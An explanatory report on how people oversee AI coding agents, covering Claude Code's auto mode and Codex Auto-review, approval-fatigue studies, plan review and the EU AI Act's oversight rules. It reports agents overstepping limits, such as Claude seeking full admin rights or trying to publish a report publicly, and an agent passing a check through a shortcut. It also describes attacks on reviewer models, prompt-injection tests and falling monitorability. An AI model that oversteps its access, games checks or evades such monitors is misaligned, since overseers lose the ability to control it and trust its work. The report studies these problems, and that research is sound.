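There is some evidence on whether human supervision of coding agents makes a difference, but most of it comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's Claude Code works directly on a programmer's computer, where it reads and edits files and runs commands that can do anything from testing code to deleting a folder. During 2026 Anthropic made the permission prompt, its main oversight feature, the exception rather than the default, and published figures to justify the change.

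### From every action to the exceptions

Claude Code used to require approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an outside survey of agents on the market, lists the same requirement. Programmers who found this tiresome could preapprove certain kinds of command or start the program in a mode that bypassed the checks.

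In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Preview of auto mode on the Team plan |
| 18–22 May | Auto mode reaches the Pro plan |
| 10 July | General release to all users |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans |
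| By 12 November | Starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

The May date comes from Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, and the August and October dates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The last row comes from the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), whose compilers checked it against the software on that date. They found that scripted sessions still begin with manual approval, as does a configuration for American health data. Users can switch back at any time, and administrators can set one mode for a whole organisation.

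In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) wrote that he had already chosen auto mode for his own work. He pointed out that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about the setting.

### How one model reviews another

Claude Code can read files and edit them inside the project without approval from the reviewing model, because a programmer can undo those edits from a saved state. The reviewing model checks most other actions, including commands and requests to outside services. It compares each one with what the user asked for and with a set of rules, such as those on destroying data or sending it elsewhere. It is not given the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision.

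When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In one case inside Anthropic, a user wanted read-only access to billing records, and the reviewer blocked Claude's attempt to assign a role with full administrative control.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, started from a different default. It runs in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. There, Codex can edit the project's files without asking, but it has no network access, and it must ask to go beyond these limits. They are the same kind of limit as the one on a file clean-up agent that cannot delete anything. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that harmful actions remain possible within the limits.

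In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex, in which a second model judges the agent's requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found another way four times and asked the user three times. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. In May 2026 OpenAI's developer documentation still listed the user as the default reviewer, so automated review was optional in Codex. Anthropic later made automated review its default.

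On 26 October, GitHub made generally available a mode for its Copilot agent in which a model approves clearly safe actions and leaves the rest for a person, according to Thomas in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*.

### Evidence of approval fatigue

Anthropic's main argument for the change was approval fatigue. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a company post from March 2026, reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent.

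Neither figure shows that people had stopped reading the prompts. If only 3 requests in 100 should be refused, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent. Fatigue isn't necessary for a high approval rate, since OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives. Anthropic adds that users reject plans far more often than single actions, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

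How people changed their settings is stronger evidence. By Anthropic's count in June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing permission for commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent of users allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed, which recalls the drivers who unplugged the seat-belt interlock. Trębacz and colleagues also found over-broad permissions among a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff.

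Outside researchers have relied mostly on asking developers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of them in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. About four-fifths used Claude Code. Asked about seven kinds of action, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Developers who carefully checked the agent's code were about as likely to do this as the rest (61 against 67 per cent, a difference well within chance).

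Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the original submissions as incomplete, careless or otherwise unusable.

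Some of this may be reasonable trust, so the reason for an approval matters. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and found that scrutiny depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn that a string of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference, so a permission system should not treat it as evidence that the user wants fewer prompts.

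Prompts can also fail people who are paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports involved both problems. Most agents still ask this way. The review *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) covers 15 systems that seek approval as they work, and most ask about single commands or calls.

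### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare people with the automated reviewer, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command, because only the text had changed. The automated reviewer then judged the same commands.

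Testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the reviewer blocked 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the shares of commands that both, only one, or neither blocked.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

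Human testers stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed, so requiring approval from both a person and the reviewer would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

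Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue doesn't explain why they caught so few at the start. If people behave the same way on real projects, users would still catch only a small share of dangerous actions even if a product asked half as many questions.

### Whether the result carries over to real work

The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code was not theirs, they had nothing to lose, and somebody had set up the environment for them. Programmers about to overwrite a week of their own work have more reason to read the prompt, so 13.6 per cent probably understates how well people protect their own projects. But people could do several times better than the testers and still fall far short of the reviewer.

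The study may also overstate the reviewer's accuracy. The reviewer compares each action with the user's request, so it should easily catch a dangerous command swapped into an unrelated task. In real work, dangerous actions often arise from the task itself. Anthropic's post in March described a harder test on 52 real cases in which Claude had attempted something dangerous that went beyond the user's wishes. The reviewer missed 17 per cent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

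A catch rate also has to be judged with the false alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the 1,053 sessions. In its March test, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. People can tolerate that rate, particularly since a blocked agent usually finds another way.

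In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action. In August it presented auto mode as matching or beating the average user, a much lower standard than a careful one, and still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

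These were real projects, but users chose their own mode. People who use auto mode often switch to manual approval for dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval makes each task safer.

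The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison would mislead if the system flagged one kind of session more often. If it flagged 1 in 100 manual sessions and 3 in 100 auto mode sessions, for example, 10,000 manual sessions would include about 6.3 with serious harm and 10,000 auto mode sessions about 7.2, and auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear. These flagging rates are invented. Anthropic does not report the real ones, which could just as easily favour auto mode.

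The grader was also a model, and Anthropic does not say whether people checked its grades. The grader could have made the same kinds of mistakes as the reviewer, such as misjudging what a user had asked for. Anthropic found the gap at every severity level, so it probably doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, but this doesn't resolve the other problems.

### Commissioned tests and outside evidence

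Anthropic paid for two further tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of coding work. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against the attacks that succeeded, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The final test included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which makes it less likely that the reviewer had simply learned the test.

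Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. However, only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the Claude models with their checks bypassed, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the Claude result. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

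As of November 2026, nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the 1,053-person study. The nearest independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had 113 participants who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

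People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven unrequested actions. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones, but people blocked 53.9 per cent of those seven. A third group set standing rules and blocked only about 40 per cent. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask first, and when it did, they usually approved the action.

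Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, and several differences between the studies could explain it. Yan described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants had reason to stay alert, and they saw too few prompts to become very fatigued. Many of the actions were also mild. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which may have been a sensible choice. Yan's study therefore supports clearer prompts, but it doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding about rare and dangerous commands.

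Anthropic sells the use of its models, so it benefits when they run longer unattended. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, described an agent that ran from ten at night until five in the morning. Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. The safety figures may still be right, but Anthropic decided which tests to run and which results to publish.

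More work also means more chances for harm. In the 1,053-person study, testers let through 86 per cent of dangerous commands, while the reviewer let through 11 per cent. Agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through the reviewer than through manual approval. The margin is smaller for the flagged sessions. If their rates are taken at face value, users would cancel the gain by running just over two and a half times as many sessions. A 25 per cent increase in code changes would not come close to that, but a company that moves from a few supervised sessions to dozens of overnight ones might reach it.

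### What is left for people to oversee

An automated reviewer can make an agent safer without involving a person, so it isn't an oversight feature in itself. People can still set the limits beforehand, deal with the exceptions and check the results.

Setting limits beforehand may be the most useful of these jobs, because it doesn't require anybody to stay alert. Engineers at Nuro have banned the most dangerous commands. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the platform manager does not let auto mode approve messages to other people, which protects outsiders who never agreed to the arrangement. Administrators can set such rules for everyone. Garner made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so a mistake in a central setting would affect all of them at once. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that no mode approves automatically, including certain deletions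 of critical folders.

Claude Code usually falls back to manual approval after several of the agent's actions have been blocked in a row, and by then the user may not have looked at the session for an hour. Like the driver of a partly automated car, the user has to take over without having followed what led up to the problem. If a script started the session, there may be nobody to ask, and Claude Code ends the run.

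Checking results afterwards works for code, which programmers already know how to review. It works less well for actions that leave no trace in the code, such as sending a file to the wrong place. Only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

A model that reviews another model may also share its blind spots. When Anthropic launched auto mode, the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models that could then serve as the agent. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer prevents the agent from persuading it, but both models could still misunderstand a request in the same way. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported how often this happens. OpenAI also cautions that Auto-review does not guarantee security and cannot be relied on against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

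Both companies still offer manual approval, and Anthropic recommends it for the most sensitive work. Prompts could work better this way, because users would see fewer of them and would have chosen to see them. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure somebody, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven kinds of action.

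## Readable plans, pauses and interruption

Anthropic's 1,053-person study found that most people let dangerous commands through when an agent asks about them one at a time, but people seem to push back more on larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, against 3 per cent of single permission requests, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026 as part of its case for auto mode. A person might therefore oversee an agent better by approving a plan, judging a finished stage of work and interrupting when something looks wrong than by answering hundreds of small questions.

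### What the rejection figures show

In the file clean-up, a plan might include the line "delete invoices more than six years old". The records manager can check that against the retention rules she knows, which she often can't do with a request to delete one file. She also sees the plan before the agent has done any work, so rejecting it takes only a minute, whereas refusing a command halfway through may leave the job in a mess.

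Some of the gap may arise simply because a plan contains more actions than a single command, though. If users object to 3 actions in 100, whether they see them singly or in a plan, the chance that a plan of 16 separate actions contains at least one they object to is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39 per cent. Users could therefore produce the gap Anthropic reports without being any more careful with plans than with commands.

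People also reject plans for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, such as preferring a different software library. Anthropic doesn't say why users rejected plans, how it counted rejections or how many bad plans users accepted. The figure does show that users don't approve plans by reflex. To find out whether people catch dangerous plans, Anthropic would have to slip a harmful step into some plans and count how many users notice, as it did with single commands.

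### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) contains the largest body of data on how people supervise agents in their own work. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured turns, which begin when Claude starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. It compared users by how many sessions they had completed.

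People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose too, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

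The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favourably, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones, doing so in only about 9 turns in 100. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which give them more to correct. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

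The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

Claude also sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Dangerous actions were not among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented one. Interruption also requires somebody to be watching. Users can easily watch the median turn, which lasts about 45 seconds, but are much less likely to watch the longest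 one in a thousand, which by January lasted more than 45 minutes.

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases), and in 11 per cent it stopped to get approval before acting. These pauses don't require the user to be vigilant, but Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

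Claude did all the sorting, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking it against the underlying conversations. The data come from one company's customers, and Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can test what an agent produces. The study also predates auto mode. New Claude Code users now start roughly where experienced users ended up, without the manual approval sessions that may have taught those users what Claude gets wrong.

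### Plausible plans that mislead

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people notice flaws in a plan. The researchers gave 248 people recruited online six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. An agent built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out. Three plans were correct and three were flawed. One group could edit the plans, a second could check and correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

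On average, the two groups that could not edit plans trusted the flawed plans 87 per cent of the time, the same rate as for the correct ones.

The clearest failure was the currency task, which required two transactions. The plan put both in a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. Although a tutorial had explained this rule, 80 to 89 per cent of the people in those two groups trusted the plan, and it failed every time. The credit-card plan is weaker evidence, because the agent completed that task correctly 78 per cent of the time without help, so people who trusted the plan were often right.

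| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Checked actions only | Edited plan only | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit-card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

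The percentages show how often the agent got the task right. Editing fixed a few of the currency plans but damaged the alarm plan, which had been correct. Over all six tasks, the groups' averages ranged from 47 to 56 per cent, and no group was reliably better than the others. Taking part in both planning and execution also made the work more demanding.

The trip example shows a limit of plan review. The plan was correct, but the agent often went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. That mistake wasn't visible in the plan, so people caught it only by checking the agent's actions. A pause after the agent chose an itinerary, and before it booked anything, would have let them check the choice in time.

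Current agents write much better plans than GPT-3.5 did, and people planning and paying for their own trip would probably read more carefully than participants who earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan or correct result. But better plans have fewer flaws, so people have less reason to look for them.

### Editing a plan with the agent

Some systems let the person and the agent work on the plan together. In Cocoa, a system for scientific research, either the researcher or the agent can take each step. Microsoft's prototype Magentic-UI goes further by letting the person and the agent change the plan and hand work back and forth after the job has begun. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes a list of steps in ordinary language and does not start until the user accepts it. If the agent needs a new plan later, it must get approval again. The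 user can pause the work, take over the agent's browser and hand it back.

The developers first tested this on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks require web searches, files and sometimes code. A second AI model played the user and could consult a human-written solution. Magentic-UI answered 30.3 per cent of the questions correctly alone and 51.9 per cent with this simulated user. It asked for help on only 10 per cent of the questions, but the simulated user also supplied an answer whenever the agent produced none, which happened on 18 per cent. If most of those answers were right, they would account for most of the improvement. A test with a simulated user also can't show what happens when people get bored and accept plans without reading them.

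The developers then watched 12 real people use the system for an hour each. Participants ran three jobs at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes from a website and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Many edited the plans to add their own preferences and found this easy, but several complained that the agent ignored their changes. Participants wanted to approve payments, but half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Two said they would rather answer several questions in one interruption than have them spread out.

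One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. Unlike in the currency task, the participant had seen the problem, so a clearer plan would not have helped. A warning that the total was based on unofficial prices might have. With only twelve participants, the study can't show how common such decisions are.

### Saved states and actions that nobody can undo

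Four of the 12 participants wanted to go back, change a step the agent had already finished and rerun the job from there. That requires a saved state. Magentic-UI regularly stores its agents' internal state, which lets a user resume an interrupted session. But restoring that state would not undo actions the agents had already taken outside the system, such as ordering a pizza.

Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible in a sample of nearly a million by its business customers' agents. At that rate, an agent that took 6,000 actions in a clean-up would take 48 irreversible ones. An employee who had to approve only those 48 might read them all, but nobody would read all 6,000. The estimate is rough, because Claude judged each action from its immediate context and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from tests.

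Before the agent takes an action, Magentic-UI checks whether it can be undone. Its developers label each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling down a page never does. Clicking a button could open a menu or complete a purchase, so a second model decides whether to ask the user.

Whether someone can undo an action also depends on when they discover the mistake. If a company keeps backups for 30 days but takes a year to notice that its tax records were deleted, the deletion is permanent. Staff can correct a wrong price on a website in seconds, but the company may have to honour orders that customers placed before the correction.

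Some irreversible actions don't appear in a plan because the agent turns to them only after an earlier step fails. At Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode's reviewer blocked the attempt. A person who had approved a plan to store the report internally would have had no warning that Claude might try to publish it. An agent therefore needs to pause before certain kinds of action, even when a person has approved its plan.

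### What a person needs at a pause

A pause helps only if the person overseeing the agent can judge its work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a Data & Society report, sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The person must know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, be able to observe how it is working, have real control over what it may do, and be able to intervene in time. Passi and Singh argue that intervention depends on the other three conditions, yet companies put most of their effort into intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

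Showing everything the agents do doesn't solve this. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, the autonomous system from which Microsoft developed Magentic-UI. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. Its five agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Checking how they reached the answer would have meant reading a log about as long as a research paper.

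Much of the report comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed the automatic check. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked.

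Another task was to classify each moment of a fly's leg movement as standing or swinging. The lead researcher first looks at a plot of the two front legs, which a walking fly moves alternately. If the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. This check takes seconds and is probably more useful at that stage than a full log, but it would miss a subtler error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program would run without errors and the plot would still look right.

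Passi and Singh chose these examples, all from one laboratory, because they were instructive, so the examples don't show how often agents fail in these ways. But the fly task is a strong example of why checking only the final answer can fail. It also shows how much a reviewer needs to know, since someone unfamiliar with the laboratory's method might have accepted the shortcut even after reading about it.

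For that reason, Passi and Singh also want employers to support oversight by giving reviewers enough time and training, and the authority to stop an agent or order a rerun. Otherwise, a reviewer becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

### Choosing how much to leave to the agent

How often an agent stops for a person is partly a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its ability, so a very capable agent can still consult its user before every step. The essay defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, and the table applies them to the file clean-up.

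| Level | User's role | In the file clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The records manager plans and does the work, and the agent helps when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | She and the agent divide the folders between them, and she can take over its share |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for her advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
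| 5 | Observer | She can read the log or switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise change what it does |

Augmentation corresponds to the first level and overlaps with the second. Permission prompts belong to the fourth level, and Feng and colleagues list thoughtless approval among that level's open problems. Products often mix the levels. A programmer can revise a plan with Claude Code, let it work alone for an hour and then take over the last step, so a single label for the whole product would poorly describe how she supervises it.

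Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure the level of help an agent needs to succeed. Testers would first run it alone on a set of tasks. If it failed too many, they would let a user approve or reject its actions, then give advice, and so on until it passed. This would not show whether a user could stop the agent from doing harm, which requires tests with planted errors.

Research at MIT offers some guidance on when a person should contribute to an agent's work. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, John Horton and Peyman Shahidi found it most efficient to group the agent's tasks together and have a person contribute at the start and the end. Renee Gosline found that well-placed friction, a deliberate obstacle that slows people down, improves results with little loss of efficiency. Michael Schrage proposes holding back an agent's decision and the reasons for it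 until someone has reviewed both, but his proposal is so far theoretical.

Horton and Shahidi's result fits a process in which a person approves the plan and later reviews the work. But they measure efficiency, and the safest arrangement may differ. If the agent emails a confidential contract halfway through the job, a review at the end comes too late. The records manager would need at least one more pause, before anything leaves the company.

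### Whether written reasoning is a reliable guide

Schrage's proposal and many others assume that a person can learn why an agent made a decision by reading the reasons it gives. Agents write plenty of reasons while they work and when somebody asks for an explanation afterwards. Passi and Singh call the explanations unstable evidence, because they are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. For example, the agent that used one fly in place of the group could have written a coherent account of averaging the flies.

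The reasoning that a model writes as it works may be more useful, because an overseer can read it before the model acts. Researchers use "monitorability" for how well an overseer can tell from such evidence what a model is doing or is about to do. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Monitorability can fall without the model lying, because its reasoning may leave out steps that matter. A safeguard that relies on reading a model's reasoning can therefore weaken when a company upgrades the model, even if nobody changes the safeguard.

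Plans are less vulnerable to this problem if software compares them with what the agent does. If the approved plan is to move closed projects to an archive, a program can stop the agent from deleting one, whatever reason the agent gives. This works only if the plan is specific, because "tidy up old folders" would permit almost anything. A person can make a similar check without relying on the agent's explanation, as the biologist does when he compares the plot of a fly's legs with the way flies walk.

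## Laws that require human oversight

The companies that sell coding agents decide which oversight features to build, and their customers mostly decide whether to use them. Lawmakers can take these decisions away from both, as Congress did with car safety in 1966. The European Union has gone furthest in doing this for AI. From December 2027, Article 14 of its AI Act will require companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them.

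### What Article 14 requires

Most of the duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to put in place. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

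Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants. The recruiter who oversees it must be able to understand what the software does badly, such as judging foreign qualifications, and notice when it goes wrong. She must be able to interpret its rankings correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. She must also be able to ignore or reverse a ranking and stop the software safely. These abilities overlap heavily with Passi and Singh's four conditions for oversight.

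The AI Act's wording on automation bias is weak. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system, such as recruiters, to remain aware of the bias, but nobody has to show that they resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also find that the Act divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between providers and deployers.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone, so a company might get round it by having an employee approve every decision without thinking. Article 14 requires the oversight to be effective, but it doesn't generally require anybody to approve each decision. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), it requires only that a person be able to override the system. An agent could therefore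 comply without permission prompts if somebody could follow what it was doing and stop it in time.

In remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two competent people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

### Whether the Act covers general-purpose agents

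The Act has no separate category for agents, according to *EU AI Act FAQ*, an unofficial summary of the EU's own answers. Article 14 applies to an agent, as to any other AI system, only if it is high-risk. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and the running of critical infrastructure.

Whether a product is on that list depends mainly on its intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, providers must state this purpose consistently in all their materials and describe the different uses of a general-purpose system, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Another firm, Arthur Cox, notes that adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the list, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for.

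Article 14 therefore almost certainly does not cover the agent that cleans up a shared drive, or a coding agent in ordinary use. It does apply if the maker sells the same agent for screening job applicants. If a customer starts using the agent for that purpose without the maker's involvement, Article 25 of the Act treats the customer as the provider, with a provider's duties. A small firm that did this would be responsible for the oversight design of a product it cannot redesign.

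### The timetable and the missing standards

Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved that date. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as technical documentation |
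| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 and related duties for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that national authorities were not ready and the harmonised standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that these standards are meant to turn legal requirements into concrete processes. The new dates apply even if the standards are late again, in which case companies will have to work out for themselves what "effectively" means.

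The delay may also leave many systems outside the rules for longer. A high-risk system on the market before the date its rules take effect comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Vendors update agents every few weeks, so whether the Act covers older agents will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the May draft covers only whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on how to comply will follow. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not specify how often an agent should pause.

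The Digital Fairness Act, a newer proposal that the Commission presented on 11 November 2026, is much more specific. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes its rules for software that buys things for consumers. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (those above a set price, for example) or none. If the agent's provider had a conflict of interest, such as being paid for proposing a purchase, the agent would have to disclose it and get the consumer's confirmation regardless of that choice. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the law, and its rules would apply a year after it came into force.

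This would make permission prompts a legal requirement, and frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue. The rule on conflicts of interest is better designed because it requires a question only for purchases where the consumer has a particular reason to be suspicious.

### Ben Green's study of oversight policies

All these rules assume that a person who can override a machine will do so at the right moments. Green (2021) tested that assumption against the research in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools used in American criminal justice and child welfare.

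Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by machines, and an agency can avoid most of these restrictions by adding a token reviewer. Another 14 rely on the discretion of the official who makes the final decision. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

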